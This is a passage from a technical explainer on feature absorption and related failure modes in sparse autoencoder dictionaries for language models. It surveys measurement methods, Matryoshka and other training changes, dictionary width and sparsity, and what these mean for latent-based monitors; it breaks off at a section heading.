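3. For each of these words, estimate how far $m$ would fall if one set each latent to zero. Integrated gradients, a faster approximation to a full ablation, gives the estimate.
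4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the dense probe classified correctly. This is the absorption rate.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but report that nearby values work about as well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 jump, 0 to 0.05 for the similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead. Most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. Step 2 matters most for the comparison with supervised monitors, because it counts a word as absorbed only if the dense probe caught it and the main latents missed it.

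Every dictionary they tested showed some absorption, including SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, varied a lot between letters, and followed no obvious pattern across layers. In a blog post, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák reports a replication on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents. The mean rate was 3.2 percent, and it rose from 1.0 percent at an L0 of 445 to 12.7 percent at an L0 of 22. The link with sparsity fits the toy model, in which training favors absorption because it requires one fewer active latent.

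Absorption does not explain every missed word. In the dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues examined in their geometric study, no single latent matched a letter exactly, and for some of the missed tokens no other latent had taken over. The model encoded the first letter of these tokens only weakly, so a dense probe would also have trouble with them, and a different dictionary would not help.

### What the original rate leaves out

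Chanin and colleagues say their rate is probably an underestimate. They count a word only if all the main latents are completely silent, but in their toy model a general latent often fired weakly alongside the one that had absorbed its direction. They also require a single dominant latent, so they exclude any word for which two latents share the letter's direction.

The method also stops working partway through the model. At around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model gives its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position doesn't change the answer, even if the latent still carries the letter. The researchers expect absorption to continue in the later layers, but could not test it this way.

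Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAE designs, revised the measure to deal with all three limits. Their version replaces the ablation with arithmetic on the probe direction. Let $M$ be the total that the main latents add along $p$, and $A$ the total that other latents add:

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{others}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M}.$$

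The score applies to words that the dense probe classifies correctly and for which $M$ is less than the activation's own value along $p$. Other correctly classified words score 0, and the benchmark averages over all correctly classified words. The calculation doesn't use the model's answer, so it works at any layer. It also registers partial absorption, because $M$ can take any value.

The formula can include a minimum size for the contributions that count towards $A$ and a limit on how many latents supply them. The published settings turn both off, so every other latent with a positive contribution counts. On "short", where the main latent adds nothing, the score is 1. If the main latent instead fires normally on a word and adds 3 units, while thirty unrelated latents add 0.1 each, the score is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5, even though a threshold on the main latent would catch the word. An average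 of 0.25 could therefore mean that the main latents missed a quarter of the words, which would matter to a monitor, or that they fired on all of them and supplied three quarters of the letter's direction, which would not.

Karvonen and colleagues used this measure to compare seven SAE designs at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption fell as L0 rose. It grew with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries showed the same trend up to a million latents. Whether general latents return in very wide dictionaries is a separate dispute. Better reconstruction did not guarantee less absorption. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

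### The charge that the revised measure over-reports

Dvořák argues that measures based on the probe direction find absorption where there is none. He tested a direction-based measure and an ablation-based one on capitalisation. With the first, he looked for a single latent that dominated all the others along the probe direction, and found one for 12 percent of 130 words, compared with 3 percent when he used random directions. With the second, he found no absorption in any of the 727 words he tested on Gemma 2 2B or the 273 he tested on Gemma 2 9B.

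He tried to rule out mundane explanations for the lack of absorption in capitalisation. The 9B model gets capitalisation right 91 percent of the time, so it can do the task. At the same layer, the ablation version detects absorption for spelling at a rate of 4.5 percent. When he degraded the spelling prompts until accuracy fell to about 90 percent, spelling still showed some absorption while capitalisation showed none.

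The published figures are consistent with one another. A rate of 12 percent with his confidence interval is what 16 hits among 130 words would produce, and the random directions correspond to about four hits. But the positive side of the argument rests on a difference of roughly a dozen words, for one property, in one family of dictionaries. He calls the effect small, and he had too few words to draw conclusions about the other properties he tried, such as common suffixes. He also tested a version with a single dominant latent, not SAEBench's published sum over all latents. The sum counts contributions more freely, so the worry probably applies to it too, but he didn't measure by how much.

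"Over-reports" here means that the measure flags a substitute latent that the model does not rely on. That matters to someone tracing how a model computes its answer, but less to someone running a monitor, who needs to know whether the main latents fired. If Dvořák's candidate words were, as in the original method, those that the dense probe caught and the main latents missed, then the main latents missed 727 words on Gemma 2 2B despite the result of zero, and no single latent would account for those misses.

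His post also shows a weakness in the ablation version. When he changed the prompts to raise spelling accuracy from 53 to 97 percent, the measured absorption rate rose from 1.1 to 3.0 percent, while the direction-based figure stayed at about 60 percent. The ablation-based rate therefore depends partly on how well the model spells under a given prompt. Neither measure can replace recall, which an engineer can compute directly whenever labels are available.

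### Matryoshka SAEs and other changes to training

Since absorption lowers the ordinary training loss, the obvious remedy is a different loss. Matryoshka SAEs use one, and in a toy model it prevented absorption. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the main part of the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert_2^2, \qquad m \in \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\},$$

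where $\hat{h}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later. If the S latent stayed silent on "short", the smallest reconstruction would lack the S direction on that word, and so would every other reconstruction that doesn't reach the "short" latent. In an ordinary SAE absorption costs nothing in reconstruction, and here it does. The loss gives no such protection between two latents in the same part of the dictionary.

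At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, against 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Both scores come from SAEBench's evaluation, so 0.49 does not necessarily mean that the BatchTopK SAE missed half the words, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train. The benefit also appeared for a concept based on meaning rather than spelling. In the small story-writing model where an ordinary dictionary's female-words latent often skipped "Lily", a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for Lily and a general female-words latent that still fired on her name.

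*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to improve on this by fixing a core of general latents in advance. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE, estimated how much each latent in its smallest part affected the language model's next-token predictions, and kept the fewest latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total estimated effect. They then trained a new SAE from scratch, carrying over only the encoder directions of those latents, which they froze. After seven rounds, they built their final dictionaries around the 197 latents that had survived the last two selections.

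They report absorption as low as or lower than that of ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. The main drawback is the computation required, since finding the core takes seven full training runs, although anyone can then reuse it. In the main version, the core latents are exempt from the sparsity limit, which raises the number of active latents (L0). This makes the comparison less even, because a higher L0 reduced absorption in SAEBench. A control version with the usual limit on all latents showed similar trends.

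Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the dictionary itself. They argue that some concepts, such as the months of the year, occupy several dimensions, so an ordinary SAE needs many separate latents to cover them. Their design, SASA, switches latents on and off in groups of six, and each group can represent a whole subspace. They compared it with three standard designs on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 24,576 latents at an L0 of 120.

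| | First letters: share carried by other latents | First letters: main latents silent or nearly so | Ten everyday categories: share carried by other latents | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 99.6% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The second column comes closest to a monitor's miss rate. It counts cases where all the main latents fall below a threshold while another latent carries a substantial part of the letter's direction. In the three standard designs, this happened for between a fifth and a third of the words. SASA had a much lower rate, but its reconstruction was somewhat worse. The last column shows how much of GPT-2's ability to predict the next token remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

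The Matryoshka SAE came last on first letters, the reverse of its result on Gemma. Its absorption score on GPT-2 also rose with L0, from 17.9 percent at an L0 of 60 to 52.1 percent at 240, whereas on Gemma a higher L0 went with less absorption. Quadrupling the width from 12,288 latents cut the BatchTopK score from 31.7 to 14.5 percent, although SAEBench had found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Model size may partly explain these reversals. Karvonen and colleagues also saw substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 Small, and suggested that small models represent spelling too weakly for the test to work well. If so, Gemma is the better guide to larger models, but the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs fix absorption still comes largely from one layer of one model.

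### Months, countries and animals

The third column of the table helps show whether absorption is specific to spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi measured it for weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals, using ordinary text that mentioned members of each category. For the standard designs, latents other than the main ones carried about half of the category's direction, more than for first letters. With BatchTopK, the main latents were silent or nearly silent in about 30 percent of cases. So a latent that appears to detect animals can stay silent on particular animals, much as the S latent does on "short".

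The exact figures deserve some caution. The TopK result varied by 18 percentage points between training runs, so the ranking of the standard designs is uncertain. The researchers scored each SASA group of latents as one unit, which makes it easier for a group to cover a category. SASA's score rose from 23.9 percent with groups of six to 43.4 percent with groups of two, close to that of the Matryoshka SAE. The L0 setting mattered as much as the design. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, the Matryoshka score ranged from 26.5 percent at an L0 of 30 to 73.2 percent at an L0 of 240.

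In work on categories, *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean something else, that "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their separate latents to a shared "fruit" direction. With such a dictionary, a fruit monitor would work but a banana monitor would fail. The paper shows that sharing gives a lower loss once the penalty per active latent reaches $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of children present at once and $\alpha$ is the strength of whatever distinguishes each child. For a single word $k$ is 1, so no penalty is high enough to favor sharing. The formula therefore agrees with the toy model that when children appear one at a time, the loss is lower if each has its own latent with the parent's direction built in.

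### Attributes that a word does not settle

None of these studies measured absorption for a safety attribute such as harmful intent or deception. How far the spelling result carries over depends on how closely such an attribute resembles a first letter.

First letters are an extreme case of situation 1, in which the entity implies the attribute. "Short" always begins with S, so a latent for the word can take over the letter's direction without being wrong. The letter also never occurs without a word, and common words appear often enough in the training text to get their own latents.

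Some attributes that real monitors target are also implied by specific words. "Sarin" nearly always implies the topic of chemical weapons, and a surname such as "Tanaka" nearly always implies a personal name. A general latent for either attribute could fail to fire on the best-known examples, because those are the most likely to have their own latents. An engineer can easily check for this by listing the common entities and computing recall for each.

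Harmful intent is different because the word "bomb" also appears in news reports, history books and film reviews. A latent for "bomb" that included the direction for harmful intent would add it to all those harmless texts and make the reconstruction worse. A dictionary could still have a separate latent for "bomb in a dangerous request", but it would need an extra latent for every such pair, and the spelling experiments don't show how often SAEs learn such latents. The experiments also don't test an attribute and an entity that appear together for the first time, since "short" and its first letter occurred together throughout the training data.

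Absorption may not occur even when a token strictly implies a feature. "Short" and "short" are different tokens, so a token implies its capitalisation as strictly as its first letter. Dvořák found absorption at similar rates for first and last letters, but the ablation test detected no absorbed words for capitalisation.

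## "Einstein" as one latent or several: what dictionary size does to attributes

A dictionary with 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small has one latent that responds to Albert Einstein. Its decoder direction contains more general directions, including ones for scientists, famous people and German things. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found this by training a second SAE on the decoder of the first. If the "Einstein" latent already adds the "German" direction to the reconstruction, a separate latent for German things is less likely to fire on his name. A monitor that watches only that separate latent could then miss him. How often this happens depends partly on dictionary width, but published results disagree on whether wider dictionaries make it more or less common.

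### A second SAE trained on the first one's decoder

An ordinary SAE learns from activations. Leask and colleagues used the 49,152 decoder directions of their first SAE as training data for a second one, which they call a meta-SAE. It has 2,304 latents of its own, or meta-latents, and rewrites each decoder direction $d_i$ as a sum of about four of their directions:

$$d_i \approx \sum_j g_{ij}\,m_j.$$

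Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the amount of it in latent $i$. The "Einstein" latent breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A rugby latent breaks down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R, among others.

These labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. To check them, the researchers showed the model the labels of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The decomposition is still far from complete, because the meta-SAE explains only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part presumably includes whatever is specific to Einstein.

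In smaller dictionaries, similar general directions have their own latents. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with those of the ordinary SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, its reconstruction became only slightly worse.

### Which latents of a larger dictionary are new

A larger dictionary can split a general latent into several specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. In one early example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A larger dictionary can also learn concepts that the smaller one lacked altogether. Leask and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call SAE stitching.

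They insert a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new latent duplicates it, so they remove the latent's counterparts from the smaller SAE and put the new latent in their place. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by decoder direction and call a GPT-2 latent new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

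By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, or 43 percent, were new relative to a dictionary half its size. One of them fires on "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent. Between SAEs of equal width, 94 percent of latents had a match, so differences between training runs explain only a small part of the 43 percent.

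The other 879 latents resembled something in the smaller dictionary. Some were near copies, some were narrower versions of one old latent, and some resembled several old latents, as a "blue square" latent resembles both "blue" and "square". So at most 879 latents recombine old ones. Swapping the 879 in usually lowered L0, the same saving that favoured merged latents in the toy models.

The net effect of dictionary size on a detector is hard to predict. Leask and colleagues trained classifiers on the single best latent for each of eight datasets, with tasks such as identifying the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text. Accuracy did not follow a consistent pattern as the dictionary grew from 768 to 98,304 latents.

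### What this means for a monitor that watches "German"

The meta-SAE result describes decoder directions and doesn't show which latents fire. On a text about Einstein, the "German" latent might stay inactive because the "Einstein" latent already supplies its direction, or both might fire and each supply part of it. An engineer can find out by running the SAE on such texts. Until then, an inactive "German" latent is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise conclude that, given splitting and absorption, an inactive latent can't be treated as absent information.

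If the "German" latent does stay silent, a probe on the reconstruction should still detect the attribute, as with "short". The meta-SAE also suggests a detector that needs no labelled training examples. For the "German" meta-latent $j$, it adds up the contributions of all active latents:

$$s = \sum_i f_i\,g_{ij}.$$

This score would rise for the "Einstein" latent as well as for a general "German" latent. Leask and colleagues did not test this extension of the method, and it could raise many false alarms, because a physics text that cites Einstein may have nothing to do with Germany.

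### A theory in which general latents return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue, more hopefully, that a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity has latents for both general and specific concepts. Their theory assumes a linear representation built from $M$ basic concepts, which they call atoms. It also assumes that at most $K$ atoms are present in any text, that none has a negative strength, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough that two different combinations of up to $K$ atoms never give the same vector.

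Their first theorem assumes that the texts cover all combinations of $K$ atoms, with strengths that vary freely. A dictionary that reconstructs every text exactly then needs at least $K$ active latents per text. If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, it needs at least $2K$ active latents on some texts.

In the researchers' example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to describe the scene in one word instead of two. To describe a tree in a field, this person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is then as large as one containing "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a tree on its own takes two words instead of one.

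Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and reconstruct only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case under four conditions:

- Each atom must occur without any given other atom in at least a fixed share of its appearances.
- The strengths must vary across their whole range, in every combination.
- The dictionary must allow $K$ active latents per text, the same number as the atoms require.
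- Training must bring the error to within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Let $q_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents then recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$q_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} q_j,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that some latent has almost the same direction as the atom, and that a threshold on this latent detects the atom with an F1 close to 1. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks and the guarantee reaches rarer atoms.

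The theorem has a proof and a machine-checked version, but its guarantee is modest. If $q_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 256 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about 16 times as many. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

A parent and child violate the first condition, because the child never occurs without the parent. A third theorem covers families in which the parent always occurs with exactly one of two children, much as a personal name is always some particular name. If the family is common enough, the theorem still guarantees one latent that fires with the parent and another for each child.

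That seems to contradict the toy models, where merging the parent into its children lowered the loss. Peng and colleagues trace the difference to the concepts' strengths. In the proof that absorption lowers the loss, $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). With a parent of strength $z_p$ and a child of strength $z_c$, the general latent would need the value $z_p - \delta z_c$. Latents cannot be negative, so this fails on texts where the child is strong and the parent weak. If there is no limit on how many times stronger the child can be than the parent, no $\delta$ above 0 works, and the general latent has to fire.

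The main toy experiment on absorption set every strength to 1, so the general latent could stay inactive without increasing reconstruction error. How far the theorem applies to an attribute therefore depends on whether the attribute's strength varies independently of the entity's. This is doubtful for first letters, since "short" starts with S to the same degree every time. It may be more plausible for sentiment or harmful intent, which come in degrees.

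### Testing the theory on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents, and increased $k$, the number of active latents, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

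At width 4,096, 72.6 percent of the latents for the Google model and 69.4 percent for Nvidia's had a match in every larger dictionary, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs. Any two of the 16,384-latent dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, usually gave no matches and never more than 15 percent.

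These figures are good evidence that many directions are stable, but they are little help in estimating missed detections. In the toy model of absorption, the general latent kept the correct decoder direction while its encoder stopped it from firing. Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when they fire, and 60 to 66 percent of those at width 4,096 persisted at a correlation threshold of 0.7. But if a latent fires on a rare kind of text and its counterpart fires on only a share $r$ of the same texts, their on-off signals have a correlation of about $\sqrt{r}$. The counterpart could therefore miss half of the texts and still count as a match.

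A test on known categories comes closer to monitoring. The researchers used the first letter and first two letters of words, the country and continent of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single best latent and threshold on half of the data and measured F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of every hierarchy. No dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in".

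For some letters, the general latent disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones. The table gives the recall of the best "starts with A" latent in the Google model's dictionaries, on words with four different beginnings.

| Width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

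At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the words that the general latent missed. Their decoder directions contained a substantial part of the "starts with A" direction, much as the "short" latent contained part of the S direction. A monitor that tracked only the general latent would have missed most words in these three groups at width 2,048 but caught nearly all of them at width 131,072.

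Peng and colleagues explain the pattern using pets as an example. A dictionary with room for one latent learns a mixture that fires on every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on both animals. With room for three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A limit on active latents can also keep the dictionary at the middle stage, because representing a dog takes one active latent there and two when "pet" and "dog" are separate.

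The second explanation seems to matter more here. When the researchers gave smaller dictionaries the same $k$ of 128 as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The control is incomplete, though, because they retrained dictionaries at widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 but not at 2,048, the width of the one in the table.

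### Why absorption grew with width in other experiments

In SAEBench, absorption of first letters grew with width on Gemma 2 2B, but Peng and colleagues found that letter detectors did best in their widest dictionaries. The sparsity setting probably explains at least some of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues' widest dictionaries also had the most active latents, whereas SAEBench set width and L0 separately. If $k$ stays fixed while the dictionary grows, more of the concepts in each activation have their own latents, but still only $k$ latents can be active at once. A merged latent then becomes more valuable because it leaves room for another. On this reading, absorption grows with width because the limit on active latents is too tight for the larger dictionary.

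The type of model could matter too. An embedding summarises a whole text, and no later layers process it. An activation in the middle of a language model represents a token in its context, along with information that later layers use to predict the next token. Such an activation may contain many more concepts, in which case $K$ would be larger and an L0 of 128 might still be too low. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next test.

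The two groups also measured different things. F1 averages over all words in a category, while an absorption score focuses on words that a dense probe classifies correctly. Suppose 10,000 words start with a given letter and the 200 most common have their own latents. A general latent that never fires on those 200 loses only two points of recall on a list where each word appears once. It would miss far more in ordinary text, where common words make up much of the total. The widest dictionary can therefore have a high F1 and still have the kind of gap found on "short".

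One experiment could settle most of this by training SAEs on one language model's activations at many widths, with a range of L0 values at each width, and measuring the general latent's recall on every word that a dense probe gets right. If the atomic theory holds for that model, some L0 should close the gaps at large widths, including on common words. If the gaps on common words remain at every L0, a tight limit on active latents cannot be the whole explanation.

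### Too few latents

Making the dictionary smaller is not a safe way to avoid absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated concepts. In the paper's simplest experiment, an SAE had a single latent for two concepts, a parent and a child, whose directions were at right angles. The parent was present in 25 percent of inputs and the child in 5 percent, always with the parent. The latent learned the parent's direction plus about a quarter as much of the child's, in both its encoder and its decoder.

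Reconstruction error alone can explain that quarter. Without a sparsity penalty, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the diagonal holds the frequency of each concept and the other entries hold the frequency of the pair. This eigenvector is proportional to $(1,\ 0.24)$. It leaves an average squared error of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that represents only the parent. The mixed latent is a worse description of the data but a better solution to the training problem.

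This kind of mixing makes the general latent fire more strongly on the child. The danger for a monitor comes from concepts that seldom occur together. When Chanin and colleagues made a second concept less likely in the presence of the first, the first concept's latent acquired a negative component of the second. A latent that computes $(a - \varepsilon b)\cdot h$ has the value 1 when concept $a$ occurs alone and $1 - \varepsilon$ when $b$ is also present, so a threshold between the two values would miss the unusual combination. A dense probe could learn the same negative weight if its training examples never contained $a$ and $b$ together.

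To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers added 64 latents to an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B and continued training. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The old directions moved much more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still moved somewhat at 65,536. In a case study, the researchers added a single latent, which fired on links to CSS style sheets. The old latent whose decoder direction lost the largest component along the new one was for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

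Hedging also affects Matryoshka SAEs, because their inner parts have to reconstruct activations with few latents, as narrow dictionaries do. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of those inner parts in the loss, giving each part about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The reweighted SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on most of their measures, and absorption remained low.

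### Too few active latents

A tight limit on active latents causes similar mixing even when every concept could have its own latent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. They started one SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its five latents took on part of the concept they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part. They write that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

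A larger toy model had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. Setting L0 to 5 affected every latent, while many were still correct at 18. An L0 that is too low is hard to detect from the usual measure of quality, because at an L0 of 5 the incorrect dictionary had a lower error than the correct one (2.73 compared with 4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is set below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Setting L0 too high can also do serious damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 concepts in which recovery by a TopK SAE fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent as $k$ rose from 20 to 50.

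On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probes across more than 100 tasks worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the dictionary in which the S latent missed "short" had an L0 of 59. This supports the suspicion that some reported absorption comes from limiting the number of active latents too strictly. But 200 is not the right setting for every monitor, since single latents for first letters had their best average F1 at an L0 between 25 and 100. Some of the results at 200 also came from probes on 16 latents, where the other latents can compensate for a gap in one.

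Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. It should be low when each latent represents one concept, and in the toy model it was lowest at the true L0. In language models the minimum was sometimes broad, so they recommend the check mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings. The embedding results are consistent with their account. Among the Google model's latents for two-letter prefixes starting with "a", the median similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, though $k$ also doubled.

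### Latents that fire across many entities

Some attributes do have a general latent, even in public dictionaries of ordinary size. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

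For each latent and each type of entity, the researchers computed a separation score. For a "known" latent, this is

$$s = \frac{\text{known entities on which it fires}}{\text{all known entities}} - \frac{\text{unknown entities on which it fires}}{\text{all unknown entities}},$$

and for an "unknown" latent the sign is reversed. They then chose the latents whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so a latent that worked only for athletes could not win. The chosen "known" latent fires on Michael Jordan, San Francisco and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" latent fires on "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

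The latents also affected the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the "unknown" latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found another latent that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain facts. Its value just before an answer predicted errors about films, cities and songs with an AUC of 0.73, which is well above chance but too low for a monitor to rely on alone.

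A name that the model barely knows is probably too rare to have its own latent, so no specific latent could take over the "unknown" attribute. "Known" is a harder case, because famous names are the most likely to have their own latents, as Einstein does. A general latent still separates known from unknown names across four entity types, so entity latents don't always displace general ones. But the general latent could still miss a few of the most famous names, because the separation score averages over all the entities of a type and would hardly change if it did.

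## 113 datasets and a "living room" latent that fails in French

First letters and famous names are a narrow sample of what a monitor might look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests a much broader one, comparing probes on latents with supervised probes on the same activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks include whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy, and whether one sentence follows from another.

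### How the comparison worked

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. The researchers repeated most of them on Llama 3.1 8B with a TopK SAE. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then. The average test set had 1,945 examples.

The SAE probes were k-sparse, using only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between training prompts with and without the concept. In trial runs, probes improved with more latents and with a higher L0, while dictionary width made little difference. The main experiments therefore used the highest available L0 at each of three widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents.

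This ranking favours latents that fire on many of the positive examples. Suppose a general latent has the value 10 on 90 percent of positives, and a specific latent has the value 50 on another 1 percent, where the general one does not fire. If neither fires on negatives, their scores are 9 and 0.5, and dozens of loosely related latents may rank between them. A probe on 16 latents could easily leave out a latent like the one for "short", which carried the S direction when the main S latent did not fire.

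The baselines were five methods that used the full activation: logistic regression (the dense probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. All were applied at layer 20, where they did best. The dense probe won most often.

### The quiver of arrows

With many methods and many tasks, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagine a practitioner with a quiver of methods, who has to pick one for each task before seeing the test data. The practitioner picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes and $m^*$ the practitioner's pick, the value of adding SAE probes to the quiver is

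$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big).$$

Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.93 on the validation data and the dense probe scores 0.92, but on the test data the SAE probe scores 0.88 and the dense probe 0.91. A practitioner who switches to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score loses 0.03 on the test data.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected no gain, because an SAE discards some information and a dense probe has enough data to find the right direction without an SAE. They hoped latents would help where a dense probe is hard to train, so they made the tasks harder in four ways.

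| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | One SAE probe against the dense probe | Worse on average |
| Covariate shift | Language, names or type of sentence in the test data | One SAE probe against the dense probe | Worse on average |

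The quiver test doesn't suit the last two conditions, because the validation data have wrong labels in one and lack the shift in the other. The researchers repeated everything except the covariate shift experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same overall pattern.

The quiver test is slightly unfair to SAE probes because each extra probe is another chance for a method to do well on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. But direct comparisons without the quiver also favoured the baselines on average. Kantamneni and Engels had published more hopeful results a few months earlier. Their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how apparent wins on noisy datasets disappeared once they had to choose the method by validation AUC.

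### "Living room" in French

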